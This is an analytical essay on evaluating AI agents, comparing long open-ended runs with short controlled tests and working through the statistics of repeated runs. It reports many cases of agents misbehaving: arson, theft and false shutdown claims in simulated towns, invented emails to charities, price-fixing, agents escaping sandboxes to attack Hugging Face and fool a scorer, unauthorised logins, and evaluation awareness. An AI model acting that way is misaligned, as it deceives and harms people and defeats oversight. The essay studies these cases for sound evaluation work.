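The mixed town had only three Grok agents, so their roles could have mattered a good deal. One of them, whose role was to gather intelligence and turn it into leverage, committed nine of the ten violations. The ten roles in the Grok town included others that were likely to cause trouble, such as a "conflict mediator" instructed to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role. Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher's rate was 3.6% with Grok and 0.07% with Claude. This is a fair point about one role, but it doesn't show how the agents in the Grok town behaved when they had the three roles that Grok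 held in the mixed town. Agents with the same model could also behave very differently in the same town. The three Gemini agents had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

The counts also disagree. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, but the company post reports 352 crimes. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, a Gemini agent, while an appendix lists 56, which may explain part of the gap. The missing 115 violations are more than ten times the Grok agents' recorded total, so it matters a great deal who committed them.

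### Three violations by one Claude agent

Akkil and colleagues also argue that Claude agents picked up coercive behaviour from their neighbours. Their evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the agent Kade in one episode. On the tenth day, after Flora had repeatedly burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Even if its underlying rate had been the same in both towns and violations were independent, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing none in that many actions. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, and it might have retaliated if somebody had. In that case, its disposition was the same in both towns and only the provocation differed. An evaluator could test this by adding one arsonist to the Claude town.

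The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. On day 12 it published an analysis of 2,110 actions in the town, which cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions for others to check later. Two Claude agents thus kept up a small research programme while their neighbours were setting fire to buildings. The episode with Flora shows that a Claude agent can retaliate, but it is weak evidence that living among badly behaved agents makes a Claude agent behave worse overall.

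The absolute rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary work outside the game. The designers supplied the tools for theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. They also gave the agents a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, while adding that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could reasonably take that as an invitation to play a part. An agent running a company's servers has no arson tool, although it may well be able to delete a colleague's files. Comparing the towns is still informative, because every town had the same temptations.

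### AI Village as a field study

AI Village is less controlled than Emergence World and closer to ordinary work. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, its agents can in principle do anything a person could do on a computer with internet access. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each goal lasts a week or more, and the agents' memories carry over from one goal to the next. According to the AI Village blog, every 40 actions the scaffold encourages an agent to write down what to remember and then start a fresh session with those notes.

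*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the first nine months, by Tekofsky, covers 19 models and 16 goals. In one of its clearest cases of a false belief spreading between agents, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people while the agents were organising an event. The others agreed that the list existed, and all of them spent more than eight hours on it. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar influence when it kept misclicking, blamed faults in the software, and led other agents to doubt their own computers.

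Agents in Emergence World's mixed town also acted on a false claim. The town hall marked a proposal to create a seventh agent as implemented, but no agent appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a letter of welcome. In each case an agent could have checked the claim, by opening the list or looking up the town's residents. A test with one agent could include a false claim from a colleague and record whether the agent checks it, but it would not show how the belief spreads once several agents repeat it to one another.

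Shared information also helped agents in a contest to play the most games. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without information-sharing in the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it had started with. This is the closest the Village has come to a controlled comparison, because the communication changed while the goal stayed the same. When the organisers gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group. Communication may therefore change what agents do without making the group much more productive.

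Tekofsky calls the Village's findings existence proofs. Each model has only one instance with one set of memories, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that instance's past. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with reports of software errors and came to expect more of them. A fresh copy might never have developed the same expectation.

### How the Village affected outsiders

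The agents' mistakes also affected people who had not agreed to take part. While working to reduce poverty and promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that one charity replied twice to the poverty emails, rejecting the proposal both times. Later, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you messages as "acts of kindness", which some recipients considered spam. The organisers then told the agents not to contact people uninvited.

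A sandbox with simulated charities could have exposed the false claims without harming anyone. It would have been less informative about the consequences, because those depended on which addresses were real and how busy people reacted to the messages.

People influenced the agents in turn, most visibly when the organisers repeated the Village's first goal. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510 in a similar number of hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to the human audience. In 2025 people could join the chat, where they encouraged and helped the agents, and they gave most of the money. By 2026 the chat was closed to the public and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The newer agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. Because several things changed at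 once, the totals can't measure the effect of any one of them, but they show that more capable agents can get a worse result when the people and agents around them are different.

*Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes a deception game in March 2026 in which only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the rest of the Village. Both succeeded on their second try, after learning from their own attempts and those of others, so a test with one round per model would have missed these successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur.

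The organisers' August post, *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, gives other examples from 2026. Agents used to cooperate with almost any request from one another, but they now sometimes refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to help DeepSeek-V3.2 push an invented performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet when GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification for a leader that the agents were to train, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and built on it, seemingly because its memory had primed it to seek consensus. GPT-5.6 Luna filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was outreach. These are single cases, and the organisers say they can't yet explain why agents sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete.

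### Customers and competitors

In Project Vend, customers influenced the agent running the shop. Anthropic's staff could message the agent, and many bargained with it. According to Anthropic's account of the first phase, in 2025, some talked it into issuing discount codes and giving goods away, and others then used those discounts to argue for lower prices. One customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was on the staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

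The original Vending-Bench couldn't have revealed this weakness because its customers are simulated by a formula that doesn't include requests for discounts. The shop's losses therefore depended on both an accommodating model and customers who enjoyed testing it. A short test could reproduce part of this by having people haggle with the agent for an hour, but the discounts took longer than that to return.

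The shop did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Anthropic had moved it to newer Claude models, given it better tools for tracking stock and customers, and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell, but the executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the executive may have shared the shopkeeper's willingness to please. Anthropic introduced these changes together, so no one can tell from the shop's accounts how much each one contributed.

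In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs places competing agents' vending machines in the same simulated location, scores each agent separately, and lets them email and trade with one another. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed that all the sellers charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The others agreed and raised their prices. Claude Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones secret.

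A short test can show whether an agent will fix prices, as long as it includes a second seller. An evaluator could give the agent one competitor and an inbox and see within minutes whether it proposes a cartel or accepts one. A longer run can also show whether the agreement holds once a seller could gain by undercutting the agreed price.

Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation. The case shows that an agent with those instructions can organise a cartel and that its competitors may join. To show an interaction effect, Andon Labs would have to vary the competitors, for instance by pairing the same model with sellers that always refuse to join, and measure how each model's conduct changes.

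### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case of agents influencing one another began in an evaluation meant to isolate them. In July 2026 OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox and its own task. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

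OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had noticed traces of one another in a service their sandboxes shared, and on the evening of 8 July one agent used the service to set up the board. More than 50 others joined the board within a few hours.

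Faults in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible, which gave them a common interest in cheating. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

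The group achieved things that no agent could have managed alone. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through others. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

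The incident is strong evidence that contact with others changed what the agents did, but the 5% figure doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is less easily drawn into such a group. To judge whether contact changed one model more than another, we would need to know how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents had the chance to join, how many had impossible tasks, and what each model did without that contact.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, although only in small trials. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They took no payment from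 OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. The main figures are probably sound because they come largely from the messages themselves, but the shares of messages on each topic are less precise.

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said elsewhere that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. So agents in supposedly separate runs had already found each other before the July board.

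The incident undermines an assumption behind almost every short test, which is that each run is a separate observation. If n runs influence one another so that any two results have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. The real correlation among these agents is unknown, and it surely varied as they joined and left. But even a weak connection can turn what looks like a very large sample into a small one. It also changes what the score measures, because an agent that uses an answer from the board gets credit for another agent's work.

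The board was outside the individual sandboxes, so agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July could find what earlier agents had left there. Resetting each sandbox would not have solved the problem. State carried over from one agent to the next, so a series of separate tests had become a single run lasting several days.

*AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* says that the episode surprised the Village's organisers less than most people, because they had already seen agents appoint themselves leaders, divide up work and pass on false ideas. They acknowledge that they picked these examples with hindsight. One important difference is that the Village's agents did not turn to desperate measures when they too were given goals that the organisers regard as impossible, such as reducing global poverty and suffering. The organisers suspect this is because nobody rewards or selects those agents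 for success. That is plausible, but the agents also had safeguards against hacking switched on throughout, an address to write to for help, and a chat that people could read.

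## Why open-ended runs are harder to analyse than controlled tests

When their goals were impossible, AI Village's agents followed the rules, while OpenAI's agents attacked a company. Each group is a single case, and the two groups differed in so many ways that reading more of the logs won't show which difference explains why they behaved differently.

Critics of long runs make the same complaint about the whole method. A long run yields a striking story, such as a town that sets itself on fire or a shopkeeper that reports a $2 fee to the FBI. Before acting on the story, a developer would want to know:

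- **What caused the failure?** By the tenth day, an agent has thousands of actions behind it, along with everything that other agents and people have done to it. All of this changed at once.
- **How often would it happen again?** One run gives one outcome, and a second run from the same start might have gone differently.
- **Would another model have done the same?** A different model takes a different first step, so by the second day the two models face different situations.

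Selective attention makes open-ended runs even harder to analyse. Emergence World's five towns produced about 70,000 actions, and a log of that size will contain something odd whichever models are in it. Those odd episodes are what researchers write up and readers remember. On this view, a long run can suggest what to test next but gives a developer little reason to prefer one model to another or to redesign a safeguard.

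### What a controlled test can isolate

In a controlled test, the evaluator changes one factor at a time and repeats each condition many times. A medical trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so any other initial differences between the groups are due to chance. An evaluator can remove even those differences by starting copies of an agent from exactly the same state.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition matters. Its agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers tested 432 configurations, varying the information the agent received, whether it reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, how long it had, and which model it used. They released 18,240 recorded runs over four tasks, about ten for each combination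 of configuration and task.

About 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration. With only one run per configuration, more than half of the apparent differences between configurations would have been noise. Averaging ten runs of each reduces that share to about a tenth.

The grid also showed effects that a single run would have hidden. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Telling the agent to verify its work barely changed how much it verified, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed this a good deal. Someone who watched one agent receive the instruction, check its answer and succeed might well have credited the instruction.

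Each of the 18,240 short runs lasted at most 5, 10 or 20 minutes. If the three limits were equally common, the runs took no more than about 3,500 hours in total, roughly the combined time ten agents spend in one 15-day town. An evaluator can use those agent-hours to make thousands of comparisons between short runs, or to observe a single sequence of events in one open-ended run.

Controlled tests can study interaction too. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started groups of eight identical agents, gave each agent a short private brief about how to divide a budget, and let some groups talk for 30 rounds. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. The study measured drift as the total change in an agent's scores on five personality factors. In another condition,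 agents wrote to themselves instead of to partners, with the same number of model calls.

| Condition | Average drift, first budget | Average drift, second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and solitary writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Agents that talked drifted about 0.9 points further than agents that only read the brief, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance at either budget. But agents that wrote alone showed about three-quarters of that effect. Having a partner accounts for only the remaining 0.23 points at one budget and 0.20 at the other, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that a long stretch of activity changes an agent's answers, but it only weakly suggests that talking to a partner adds to the change, so the paper's title claims more than the results support.

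Over two weeks in a town, agents both talk to others and produce a great deal of text, so observation alone can't separate the effects of the two. Without the solitary condition, in which agents ran alone, the whole change would have looked like social influence.

### How few independent observations a long run contains

Ten agents in one town look like ten observations. They share a history, however, so the result for one agent partly predicts the results for the rest. Suppose each agent's result has variance σ², and any two agents in the same world have correlation ρ. The average over a world of m agents then has variance

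(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Dividing the number of agents by the factor in square brackets gives the effective sample size, by the same reasoning as for OpenAI's linked runs. For n agents in total, in separate worlds of m agents each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten agents in one world with a correlation of 0.5 between them count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding agents to the same world hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is two. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people rating chatbot answers. Adding worlds helps much more, since fifty agents split evenly across five worlds count as about nine independent agents, compared with fewer than two if they all share one world.

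The 0.5 is only an illustration. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 in their groups. At 0.13, eight agents give about as much information as four independent ones. But their outcome was a questionnaire, and violence in a town may be much more strongly correlated, since one punch tends to provoke another.

Some outcomes belong to a whole world, and then the number of agents in it is irrelevant. A town either collapses or survives, so each run is one observation. If the probability of collapse is p, the chance that three runs all survive is (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

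p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

Three runs without a collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse probability of up to 63%. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 runs without a collapse, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. At the same confidence, a single run that ends in collapse rules out only probabilities below 5%.

*ODD+LLM* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for simulations with language models, shows how one run can mislead. In its naming game, 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points when they match. Agents tested individually leaned towards M, but in full simulations, with 20 runs per condition, the group settled on M only 35% of the time. A single run therefore had about a one-in-three chance of suggesting that groups favour M. Even 20 runs don't firmly establish which letter groups favour, because 20 tosses of a fair coin would split 7 to 13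 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

The naming game is also evidence against short tests. An evaluator who had tested only individual agents would have predicted the wrong letter for most groups. Discovering this required running the agents as a group many times.

Long runs can be repeated when the simulated world is cheap to run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated 30 days of a technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate month-long periods from a real forum. It criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs, which give no measure of uncertainty. *SocioVerse2* (2026) repeats its small simulations but runs its longest ones, which cover several years of economic data, only once, on the grounds that repeating them would exceed a typical research budget.

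### The limits that Kapoor and colleagues concede

Advocates of long runs accept much of this. Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of open-world evaluations. Their general defence of these evaluations is that control weakens a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the property it is supposed to measure.

| Limit | Why it arises | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and similar evaluations may give incomparable results | Standardising a task is part of what makes it unlike real work |
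| Comparability | Two runs of one agent can differ more than two agents do | None; these evaluations show what an agent can do and should not rank agents |
| Best-case results | One success says little about a typical attempt | Report success per dollar, or over many attempts, where this is feasible |
| Expertise | Judging an open-ended result takes specialists and a lot of their time | Experts notice shortcuts and partial successes that automatic scores miss |
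| Incomplete log reading | Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens | Publish the logs so that others can search them, which helps in part |
| Blurred success criteria | People may step in, so some of the success may be theirs | Record each intervention; the same help gets an agent past irrelevant obstacles |
| Changing environments | The internet changes, and an agent may find a solution there instead of working one out | None; benchmarks that use the internet share the problem |

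Most of the replies give a reason to accept the limit but don't remove it. For example, outsiders can use published logs to check whether an agent did what the researchers report, but not whether it would do it again.

How much a limit matters depends on the claim. Kapoor and colleagues' CRUX agent published an iPhone app in its only full attempt, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. A company that wants to rely on such an agent needs a far better estimate. Even a 5% rate would be a useful warning for Apple, since a spammer can try twenty times. Similarly, a single failure, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, shows that such a failure is possible. The critics therefore have a strong case against claims about how often or why something happens, but a weak one against claims that it can happen.

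The logs of an open-ended run can take months to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a later CRUX run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens, which would take around four months of full-time reading at an ordinary speed. Subagents produced 89% of the text, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would have missed most of the work. A human operator also sent 57 messages during the run. The operator was supposed to fix practical problems and leave the research alone, but a reviewer has to read the messages to judge how much help the agent had.

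Evaluators use language models to read the logs of open-ended runs. Pilditch and colleagues, who built a tool for this purpose, warn that the finding can change with the analyst's choice of judge model, its instructions or the unit it labels. Several judges may agree and still all be wrong, so analysts have to compare their labels with independent evidence.

### Auditing deception in Emergence World

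Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions in their five towns and flag deliberate falsehoods. They then checked every flag against the town's records, including a ledger of all credit transfers. The GPT-5-mini town had no flags.

| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Not deception | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
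| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The audit confirmed 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the others could not be checked. About half of all the flags in the Gemini town concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. Of the flags that could be checked, the audit confirmed a little under two-thirds in each town.

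In many of its mistakes, the classifier flagged agents that had told the truth. One agent in the Gemini town correctly accused another of stealing five credits and committing arson, but the classifier marked both accusations as fabricated. It received actions in batches of 50, with at most 300 characters of detail for each, so the theft itself could easily be missing from its input. It also gave the deception label to open offers to pay for votes, which may be corrupt but weren't lies.

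An evaluator who plants a false claim in a short test knows which statements are true before the agent speaks. In an open-ended run, the evaluator has to check the agent's statements against records, and some statements can't be checked because no relevant record exists.

The audit also found that the Claude town, which had the fewest crimes of the five, had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. A developer would therefore rank the towns very differently depending on whether they measured only crimes or only lies.

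The figure of 18 is also uncertain. An agent that tells the same lie to five neighbours gets five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. In the 11 declared experiments, agents spread false claims to see how the town would react, under rules the town had adopted, and the audit leaves open whether to count them. The totals are also minimums, because the classifier skipped some batches when requests failed.

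Comparisons between runs also depend on when they end. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day. By then, the Grok town had its four confirmed deceptions and all its agents were dead. If the study had stopped after nine days, the Claude town would have looked more honest. This is some of the better evidence that a shorter run can miss a failure, although it comes from one run and a handful of episodes.

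The results also depend on whether attempts or completed acts are counted. Agents in the Grok town offered to trade for votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the audit found two completed vote trades and no completed bribes.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It threatens any evaluation, short or long, meant to predict how a model will behave in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring the problem, states that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated.

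The best evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested comes from experiments that vary this belief directly. In peralice's small study, for example, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut far less often when it was told it was in a benchmark. Simply comparing runs where a model is aware of being tested with runs where it isn't gives weaker evidence, because whatever makes a scenario look artificial may also make good behaviour easier.

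*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In dangerous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes when they gave a single reply, but in 6% when they controlled the robot and saw the results of their actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that entire gap and was present in a fifth of episodes, the test would understate the rate of unsafe actions by about three percentage points.

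Suspecting a test didn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer. It then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes.

An artificial setting can also make models look worse than they are. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that a model that misbehaves in a fictional scenario may only be playing the part it thinks it has been given. The same could be true of an agent that uses Emergence World's arson tool.

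Long runs could make an agent more likely to realise it is being tested, even if they are realistic. If an agent has one chance in 1,000 of noticing something artificial at each action, it has an 86% chance of noticing by its 2,000th. It may then write the discovery in its notes and carry it through the rest of the run. Vending-Bench 2 lasts thousands of messages, and Fable 5.2 still recognised it. The drop in awareness from 19% to 6% in *SayDo* seems to suggest that long, realistic runs would help, but an agent that sees the results of its actions is not necessarily running for days, and the robots in *SayDo* were in a simulation throughout.

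Realism looks more promising than length for keeping models from suspecting a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes work in which a new model continued real conversations between users and another model, with identifying details removed. Models suspected a test about as often in these continued conversations as in ordinary use. A live run with real customers should have a similar advantage, though I know of no direct comparison between long live runs and short replays.

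All these rates also count only the suspicions a model puts into words, so a model that suspects a test but doesn't mention it would count as unaware. *SayDo* could report little about the GPT models, which rarely returned their reasoning. The scanner in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) likewise looks for awareness that a model expresses.

Kapoor and colleagues told the CRUX agent that it was in an evaluation. They thought that hiding this from capable models was becoming impractical, especially because the researchers publish their evaluations and later agents may read about them. They also argued that awareness matters mainly when testing alignment, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. Telling the agent also let them explain which kinds of help would not count against it, so that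 it would ask when it should instead of struggling on alone.

The argument holds for the app but not for all of the run's findings. The invented phone number concerns the agent's conduct, and the instructions may have helped cause it. A run can be good evidence of what an agent is able to do even if it is poor evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody has mentioned a test.

### Cost and harm to outsiders

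More runs would answer many of the critics' objections, but long runs are expensive. In the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, reported costs range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. The 29 runs needed for a 10% bound would cost about $29,000 for the App Store task, at about $1,000 each, and $580,000 for Carlini's C compiler, at $20,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the App Store bill by a factor of ten, because nearly all of it was spent on checking Apple's queue.

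Repeating an open-ended run can burden people outside the evaluation. Before the App Store run, the researchers did two rehearsals but stopped both before submission to avoid adding to the workload of Apple's reviewers. Twenty-nine full runs would have sent those reviewers 29 trivial apps. Repeating a sandboxed test normally uses only the evaluator's own money and time, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that a sandbox can fail.

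Repeating an open-ended run to learn how often something happens can burden people outside the test. AI Village's agents tried to send about 300 unsolicited emails. The evaluator can restart the agents, but can't take back an email that someone has read. Repeating that episode 29 times would mean nearly 9,000 more attempted emails.

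## Ways of using short tests and long runs together

AI Village has already shown that its agents can invent claims about charities, and what they were doing when it happened. To measure how often they do this, an evaluator can rebuild that situation in a sandbox with simulated charities, run it a few hundred times and count the invented claims, without having the agents attempt another 9,000 emails.

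Most proposals for combining the two kinds of evaluation start with a long open-ended run to find a failure and the conditions around it. Short bounded tests are then used to measure how often the failure occurs under those conditions, isolate its cause by changing one condition at a time, and check whether a repair works. Another long run is used to check whether the repair holds once state has built up again.

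The proposals differ mainly over what the long run should be and what it is for. OpenAI uses limited internal deployment because it thinks no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues want public evaluations that give early warning of what agents can do at their best, and leave average performance to benchmarks. Akkil and colleagues, who are concerned with approving agents for use, consider short tests necessary but would also test a model among the mix of agents it will encounter. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order. They start with short tests, use them to predict how the long run should go, and investigate where the prediction is wrong.

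### OpenAI's repair of its long-running model

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in 2026 with the model that had got around its sandbox to publish a result on GitHub:

1. It let the model work inside the company under monitoring, which revealed the failures.
2. It paused access.
3. It wrote new adversarial evaluations based on the incidents. It wanted these to resemble real use both in the situations they contained and in how long they ran.
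4. It retrained the model to remember instructions over long runs and to take fewer unauthorised actions.
5. It added the monitor that reads the whole trajectory, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue.
6. It replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.
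7. It restored limited access and kept monitoring. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The new safeguards did better in these replays. OpenAI rated every missed incident as low in severity, but a stricter reviewer might have rated at least one higher. In that incident, after finding that a resource had disappeared, the model logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees.

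OpenAI also reports that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. The cycle depends on this link, because a short test is only useful for checking repairs if better scores go with safer behaviour in long runs. OpenAI gives no figures for this link, or for the number of environments, replays and actions caught.

OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its misaligned action in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the environment is reconstructed imperfectly. If the model behaves well, the replay doesn't show whether the monitor would catch the misaligned action, and the good behavior could be due to the retraining, luck or a missing detail in the environment. OpenAI could separate these explanations by replaying each environment many times with all four combinations of the old or retrained model and the old or new safeguards. If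 even the old model with the old safeguards rarely misbehaved, the replay would be a poor test.

OpenAI also built and evaluated the safeguards itself. It chose the environments, rated the severity of what the safeguards missed and decided to restore access, and it had an interest in getting a valuable model back into use. It seems to have used the same incidents to design the safeguards and to test them, which would make the results look better than they would on new failures. An outside evaluator could hold back some incidents and use only those for the final check.

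By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is some evidence that the repair worked. But a week earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The company's statement is about internal use, so the attack doesn't necessarily contradict it, but a few weeks without serious incidents in internal use are weak evidence about other settings.

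### Turning operating histories into tests

Andon Labs lets agents run radio stations as well as shops. A listener once asked a station run by a Gemini agent for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. This showed that the failure could happen but not how often, and Andon Labs couldn't run hundreds of radio stations to find out. Instead, the company copies a business at a chosen moment. The copy keeps everything the agent has accumulated in real operation, and a simulation supplies what happens next.

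Andon Labs gave four models the same song request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. But zero plays in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, so the test can't show that those two models would always decline. In some runs, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but the agent played it anyway. A scorer that looked only for expressions of concern would have scored those runs incorrectly.

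The history came from a station that a Gemini model had been running, so the other models inherited choices they might not have made. Menon and colleagues found in their takeover runs that an inherited history can change what a model does.

Petersson reports that agents in these copies showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked the agent in a copy of the San Francisco shop, it replied that it was running a real store. The agent might still reach a different conclusion after a thousand simulated customers, so the method is best suited to short continuations, while most of the agent's memories are still real.

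Copies could also settle comparisons between agents that real operation can't. Andon Labs replaced the Gemini agent running its café in Stockholm with GPT-5.5, and the café's results seemed to improve. But Gemini had run the café through the publicity of its opening, so the two agents faced different conditions. Starting both from the same copy would remove this difference. The copy would still lack any facts that nobody had recorded. For example, the GPT agent once concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them. A simulation built on those sales records wouldn't show how many people want coffee at night.

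A similar method works on a much larger scale with ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations and replacing the old model's reply with one written by a new model. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then compared them with the rates after release. Across this and earlier releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

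A single long run can't provide frequencies like these. But OpenAI mainly regenerates one reply per conversation, so the method would miss a failure that builds up over many of the new model's own actions. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Branching from a saved state

An evaluator who controls the whole environment can save the agent's complete state at several points in a long run, restart many copies from a saved point, and change one thing in some of them. This method, called branching, can show what causes a behavior as well as how often it occurs.

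In an invented example, an agent emails customers' data to an outsider at step 8,000 of a long run. The evaluator then runs 200 short continuations from each of three starting points, with each continuation lasting 200 steps.

| Starting point (invented figures) | Failures in 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
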